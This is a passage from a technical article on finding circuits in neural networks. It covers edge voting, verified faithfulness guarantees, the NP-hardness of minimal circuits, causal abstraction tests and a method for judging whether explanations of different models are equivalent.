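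Other findings were more stable. The researchers ranked training methods by the size of the resulting circuits, and the rankings agreed when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. They also found "bridge" nodes, which appear in the circuit for a compound task but in none of the circuits for its simpler parts. Removing these nodes from a sparse model reduced accuracy on the compound tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed above 99%. Because removing the nodes tests what they do, this is better evidence that they help combine the steps than any overlap score could be.

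Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which graph they extracted, the selection rule and its threshold, how they broke ties, and what overlap to expect by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues' working definition makes a circuit relative to the method used to find it, so it requires much the same information. Under this definition, "the circuit for this task" is an incomplete description because it leaves out the method.

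### Voting on edges

Another response is to run the search several times and keep the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. In their experiments, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Voting works less well when a model has several interchangeable routes. If three routes are equally good and each of three runs finds a different one, no edge on any of them gets two votes, and the final circuit contains none of them. Requiring unanimity makes such omissions more likely, which probably explains why the edges common to all five sets did so badly in the largest model. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 736 GPU hours needed to extract the 75 circuits for the copying task.

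### Guarantees and the cost of the smallest circuit

The guarantees that Hadad and colleagues prove for image classifiers take the form

‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at α, Z is the range of inputs and δ is the largest difference allowed. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. A similar condition covers a range of substitute values.

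Circuits found by testing sample inputs stayed within the limit over the whole range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so every time and were slightly larger. For recognising handwritten digits, the proven circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampled ones, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

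A guarantee of this kind can rule out circuits that work only on the sampled inputs, but it can't identify a single circuit when several always work. All five subset-minimal circuits in the XOR example would pass, since they match the network on every input.

Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. The number of faithfulness tests needed depends on the grade of minimality. For a graph with 32,000 edges, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests. A single pass that tries to remove each edge once takes 32,000 tests. Repeating the pass until no more edges can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take roughly a billion tests.

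One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their guarantees are monotonic when the guarantees cover a wide enough range of inputs and substitute values. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic. In the XOR example, v₁ is faithful, but v₁ and v₂ together aren't. Shi and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit went up and down as they removed edges, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

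Even with monotonic faithfulness, the smallest circuit overall is hard to find. A blocking set is a group of parts such that every faithful circuit needs at least one of them. In the three-head example, a and b form a blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit is the smallest collection that includes at least one part from every blocking set. Finding that collection is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that are thought to have no fast solution. Software can often solve particular cases, and the researchers used it to find or approximate the smallest circuits in small image classifiers. In 2025, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed more generally that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

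### Matching an algorithm

Unlike these rules, causal abstraction requires the researcher to state what the circuit computes, as an algorithm that the network must match. The researcher writes down the algorithm's variables, says which part of the network holds each one, and checks that changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

Lange and colleagues used the function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). To test the claim that a certain group of neurons holds the result of a XOR b, a researcher first runs the network on an input where both XORs are true, so the output is true. They then replace the group's activations with those from an input where a XOR b is false. If the claim is right, the output should become false. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. A lookup table may fail these tests because it has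 no separate place for a XOR b.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used swaps of this kind to check their conclusion about word frequency. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than overlap because it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC selected.

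However, a match doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that matched the same small network. The test also depends on how freely researchers can map parts of the network to variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result suggesting that the test may rule out almost no algorithms if the mapping is unrestricted.

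Formal definitions of a circuit can be too permissive as well. Sun and Toneva define one as a causal graph with three properties. Its input comes from the task, its hidden variables are real-valued, and a path leads from the input to a variable that equals the model's output on the task. A graph with a single node satisfies all of these if that node computes the entire network:

v₁ = h(U)

where U is the input and h is the model. This "circuit" is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this and don't require minimality, because minimal circuits are so hard to find. But asking for the fewest nodes would only make matters worse, since no graph can have fewer than one. Minimality helps only after the researcher has fixed a list of small parts to choose from, so the choice of nodes has to come before the rule for selecting them.

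They propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, rather than naming a single correct circuit. To estimate this, they make variants of each model that should work the same way, then check whether they can tell from a variant's internal representations which model it came from. A score near 1 means the models can't be told apart by their variants' representations.

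They first tried this on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

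The test can therefore compare two models before anyone has explained either of them, but for language models it still needs a circuit to start from. Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components that earlier studies had placed outside the indirect-object circuit. If those studies left out something important, such as a backup head, the variants may not work the same way as the original.
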